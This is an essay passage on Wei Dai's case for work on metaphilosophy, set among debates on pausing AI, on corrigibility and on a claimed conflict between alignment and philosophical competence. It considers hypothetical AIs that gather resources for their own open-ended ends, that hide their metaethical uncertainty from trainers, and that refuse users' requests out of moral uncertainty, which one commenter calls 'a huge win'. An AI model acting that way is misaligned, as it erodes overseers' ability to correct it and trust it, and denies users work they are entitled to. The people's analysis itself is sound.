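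A philosopher who had moved into AI safety gave Dai a more detailed case for waiting. A person has to read and think hard about at least ten papers to understand a question such as how to resolve the standard debates in decision theory, and probably has to write a book to answer it. Even then, few other philosophers will agree. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics and metaethics, and convinced very few philosophers. In some fields, such as population ethics, there are proofs that every possible theory has some unwelcome implication, so philosophers differ over which implications to accept.

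This philosopher expected aligned AIs to be assistants with no philosophical views of their own to act on. These AIs could set out every view on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this, and their successors can't fully trust even that part.

Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If each argument has three serious replies, the tenth round alone contains 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, arguments. Someone who reads 20 a day, 250 days a year, would need about 12 years to read them all. An AI without good judgement might also explore the wrong branches, and philosophers who read the same part of the map could still disagree about it. If decisions were urgent, many people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions too.

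Waiting works best for questions that aren't urgent. Dai's main worry is an AI that is otherwise aligned and must quickly make many important decisions, such as which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, and whether to carry out a request that might harm its user. It couldn't always ask the user, who might not know the answer either. When someone asked why philosophy deserved more attention than economic policy, where AI advice might also seem good but be bad, Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies.

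In a separate discussion, someone who found Dai's writing persuasive gave a 30–40% chance that a superintelligent AI aligned with its users' intentions would be philosophically competent by default. "Competent" here meant only that it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. If the chance of alignment is 70% and the chance of competence given alignment is 35%, waiting succeeds about 25% of the time. Raising the chance of alignment to 80% would bring this to 28%, while raising the chance of competence to 45% would bring it to about 32%. On these numbers, adding ten percentage points to the chance of competence helps twice as much as adding them to the chance of alignment.

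### Safety first, or time first

The other two people Dai described, C and D, did not expect the problem to solve itself, but put other parts of AI safety first. D claimed a comparative advantage in "intent alignment", which means getting AIs to try to do what their users want. Dai thought the four positions were far from showing that "humanity has got this handled".

D's reason is a good one for D, but it can't apply to everybody. Comparative advantage depends on what a person would otherwise do, so somebody must have it in metaphilosophy. The most likely candidates are philosophers whose skills are of little use in programming or machine learning. One participant in a later discussion asked whether even a single full-time researcher on the subject was too many. For someone who gives Dai's worries any real weight, the answer is probably no. Having one such researcher is a much smaller commitment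 than putting metaphilosophy ahead of safety work in general.

Connor Leahy, who was running the AI company Conjecture at the time, disagreed about urgency. Although he doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, he cared about the subject and said he wished he could work on it full time. He considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent than government regulation and AI safety, because he expected people to die soon without very rapid progress on both. He thought any route to a really good future requires avoiding extinction in the next five years. He wanted legal limits on the computing power developers can use to train a model, and thought a few more decades would allow real progress on institutions, public reasoning and metaphilosophy together.

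Leahy also thought that philosophers learn most when reality corrects them. He recommended building a company or an institution, since raising money, debating people and failing had cleared up more of his own confusions than reading had. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had done it successfully. Leahy answered mainly from his own experience, saying it had helped with everything from practical decisions to understanding his own values. Running a company could well make someone a better judge of people, but it is harder to see how it would help decide how much an insect's welfare matters.

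Both men want more time, but for different purposes. Dai observed that most campaigns for a pause ask developers to stop until they solve a technical problem such as AI deception. If they solve it quickly, the pause ends and people have less time for everything else. In his view, alignment research could therefore do harm by succeeding too early. Leahy agreed that a solution that only looked good would be bad, but replied that a real one would lower the risk of extinction, even though a dangerous period of misuse would follow. Leahy's point is hard to dispute if a pause is unlikely to last anyway, because any alignment problem left unsolved would still be there when development resumed.

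Dai has since argued that people probably can't reduce some dangers other than AIs seizing power to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. People may need to understand consciousness to treat AIs well, and to solve metaphilosophy to defend themselves against AI persuasion. He prefers a pause combined with making humans more intelligent, so metaphilosophy is not his first priority either.

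He has two reasons to work on it in the meantime besides the chance of success. One is that a failed attempt would be evidence that the problem is hard, though how strongly this supports slowing AI down depends on the size of the attempt. Few governments would change their plans because one person got stuck, but they might listen if 100 well-funded philosophers and computer scientists tried for five years and reported that they were no closer to a solution. An attempt that size would also take people away from other work, and the result might come too late.

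His other reason is that, since 2012, metaphilosophy had seemed to him the least likely to do harm of the AI-related subjects he could work on. Research that makes AI more obedient or more capable can backfire. Leahy disagreed with the strategy but called this reasoning "very morally defensible". A low risk of harm is a good reason for a cautious person to choose the subject, but it doesn't make the work more likely to help.

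Dai also now puts more weight on explaining the problems to people who don't yet see them. In the June 2026 interview with Forethought, he discussed "illegible problems", crucially important issues that hardly anyone is aware of. The philosopher who favoured waiting agreed that explaining them is valuable, mainly because people would then be more likely to use future AIs to solve them. Explaining the problems takes few resources and is useful whether or not it is right to wait before trying to solve them.

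### Safety schemes that don't depend on a philosophical view

Another way to save time is to reduce the number of philosophical questions that need answers. Dai has advised alignment researchers not to rely on their own favourite theory of metaethics, for the same reason that programmers should not rely on home-made encryption. He encourages people to invent new ideas in both fields, but thinks nobody should build anything important on a new idea until others have examined it thoroughly and agreed that it is sound. His first suggestion was to design safety schemes that don't depend on controversial philosophy, and to explain why each scheme would still have a good or acceptable result under every position that people plausibly hold.

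Moral realism and anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts, make a good test.

| Scheme | If there are moral facts | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does what its users want | Users may want something wrong, and the AI will help them do it | Users get what they want, though they might want something else after reflection |
| The AI does what is objectively good | The result is good if the AI discovers the facts | The instruction refers to nothing, and nobody can predict what the AI will do |
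| The AI does what is objectively good if anything is, and otherwise what people want | The result is good if the AI discovers the facts and recognises them as facts | People get what they want if the AI recognises that there are no moral facts |
| The AI accepts correction from people and has no moral aims | People can still discover the facts and act on them | People can still work out what they want |

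One of Dai's readers proposed the third scheme and noted that it assumes there is a definite answer about whether moral facts exist. The AI would also have to find that answer, and the question is one of the hardest in metaethics.

In the September 2026 interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog leaned towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, but he expected them to converge. If they do, the choice between the first two matters much less. However, convergence is itself controversial. It seems to require either that there are moral facts and human reflection tends to find them, or that "objectively good" just means what people would want on reflection.

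The fourth scheme seems to do best. In Wilbin's account of an interview with the AI safety researcher Max Harms, Harms proposes training AI with the sole goal of being "corrigible", meaning that it defers to human control. It would have no moral values and no separate aim of being harmless. Its goal wouldn't depend on whether there are moral facts, so its designers wouldn't need to settle that question.

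It passes the test mostly by leaving philosophy to the people in charge. They can still discover the moral facts, but they may never look, or may use the AI to do something terrible first. Somebody also has to decide whose corrections the AI should accept, and if the choice is a dictator, both realists and anti-realists could find the result appalling. Anti-realism doesn't guarantee an acceptable result either because, as Carlsmith argues, people may care how an AI extends their moral practices even if no way of extending them is objectively correct.

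Postponing a question can also favor some moral views over others. Anyone who is sure that insects matter as much as people will see each year of delay as a catastrophe, while others will see it as a sensible precaution. A plan can be acceptable under every view about whether moral facts exist and still unacceptable under some views about what those facts are.

Dale and Saad propose a harder test in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that natural selection shaped people's moral judgements to help them survive and reproduce, whether or not those judgements were true. If moral facts exist independently of us, it would then be a coincidence if our judgements matched them. Some philosophers conclude that people should revise their values drastically. Dale and Saad argue that an approach to alignment is incomplete if it can't handle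 such arguments, and that a system that becomes unaligned after encountering one is probably vulnerable in other ways too.

An AI that has learned human values could fail this test by accepting the argument and abandoning those values. A corrigible AI has no moral beliefs to lose, but a similar argument applies to its deference, since it defers only because developers trained it to. Designers would need to show that the AI keeps deferring after it understands this. The people giving it instructions could also be persuaded to change their values, and corrigibility does not protect them from that.

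Schemes of this kind may still work well enough for a while. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, current AIs understand what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty from very early in their development. This makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations, though an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. If the concepts do shape AIs' motivations, ordinary ideas of honesty and obedience might be enough for the first few years, without anyone having to say what grounds them.

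### Can an AI be both aligned and good at philosophy?

The plans to wait assume that AIs can both serve people faithfully and reason well about philosophy. In December 2025, Dai gave a reason to doubt this in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Since metaethics is unsolved, a competent reasoner should be uncertain about the nature of values and take seriously some positions that imply serving humans is sometimes wrong. For example, if there are moral facts, an AI should probably follow them even when its users want something else.

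Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that moral facts exist, and a 25% chance that, if they do, they forbid what its users have asked for. It should then think there is a 10% chance that obeying is wrong for this reason alone. Training that rewards complete certainty that obeying is right penalizes the AI for this estimate.

Dai thinks a competent person in this position would try to keep their options open by gathering generally useful resources and avoiding possible moral catastrophes until they had solved moral philosophy. It seems a competent AI would do the same for itself. But an AI that gathers resources for purposes it hasn't yet chosen is close to what safety researchers most want to prevent, so developers would have good reason to train AIs not to do this.

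He expected that training to distort the AI's philosophy in one of several ways. It might become a convinced anti-realist, because that view creates the least doubt about serving humans. It might say it is uncertain about metaethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might realise it shouldn't be certain and hide this. Corrigibility has a similar problem, because a competent AI would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters.

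One commenter thought that Dai was asking for the wrong thing, and that what matters is whether the first powerful AIs take control, kill people or cause other irreversible losses. An AI that refused a request because it was morally uncertain would be "a huge win", as long as it didn't then ruin everything. The commenter also argued that if people in a slave-owning society had trained an AI simply to repeat their values, it would have defended slavery, so training should leave room for people's values to improve. Corrigibility could be a safe step towards that.

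Dai answered that a philosophically competent agent would be uncertain about all its basic values, including the value of deferring to people. The commenter replied that this confuses what an agent values now with what is ultimately good. An AI could simply value deference, as a person likes music, while being very uncertain about what is good or what its users want. Its confidence in deference wouldn't make anyone's mistakes permanent, because a corrigible AI lets people change it.

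A civil servant can think a policy is probably mistaken and still carry it out faithfully, so it is possible to disagree and still defer. But civil servants resign when they become sure that a policy is monstrous, and Dai explicitly assumed AIs whose philosophical beliefs can affect their motives. The reply requires an AI that keeps deferring despite its own best arguments against doing so, and nobody has shown how to train one without also making it worse at finding such arguments.

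Another commenter was less worried, arguing that if an AI announced it had discovered an inhuman true morality that required it to do terrible things, its developers must have got its metaethics wrong and should build a different one. Developers probably would do that, and they might well be right. But they would be keeping whichever AI agreed with them, which is an example of the selection that worries Dai.

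A reader suggested dividing the work among several systems. One would do philosophical research without thinking of itself as an agent with a stake in the results. Another would use that research to plan strategy for people, and a third would just follow instructions. The reader wasn't sure that this would remove the conflict. The suggestion seems the most practical of the replies, because developers could train the research system for good philosophy and the others for obedience. But the planning system would still need enough philosophical skill to use the research well, and the same arguments could mislead it.

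If the conflict is real, it weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, raising the chance of alignment from 70% to 80% raised the chance of success from 25% to 28%. If the same training lowered the chance of competence from 35% to 30%, the chance of success would be 24%, no better than before. Developers could check for this loss of competence by testing a model before and after alignment training on a collection of rated arguments like the one Cooper and colleagues published. If its judgement got worse only on arguments about AI values and obedience, that would be evidence for Dai's prediction.
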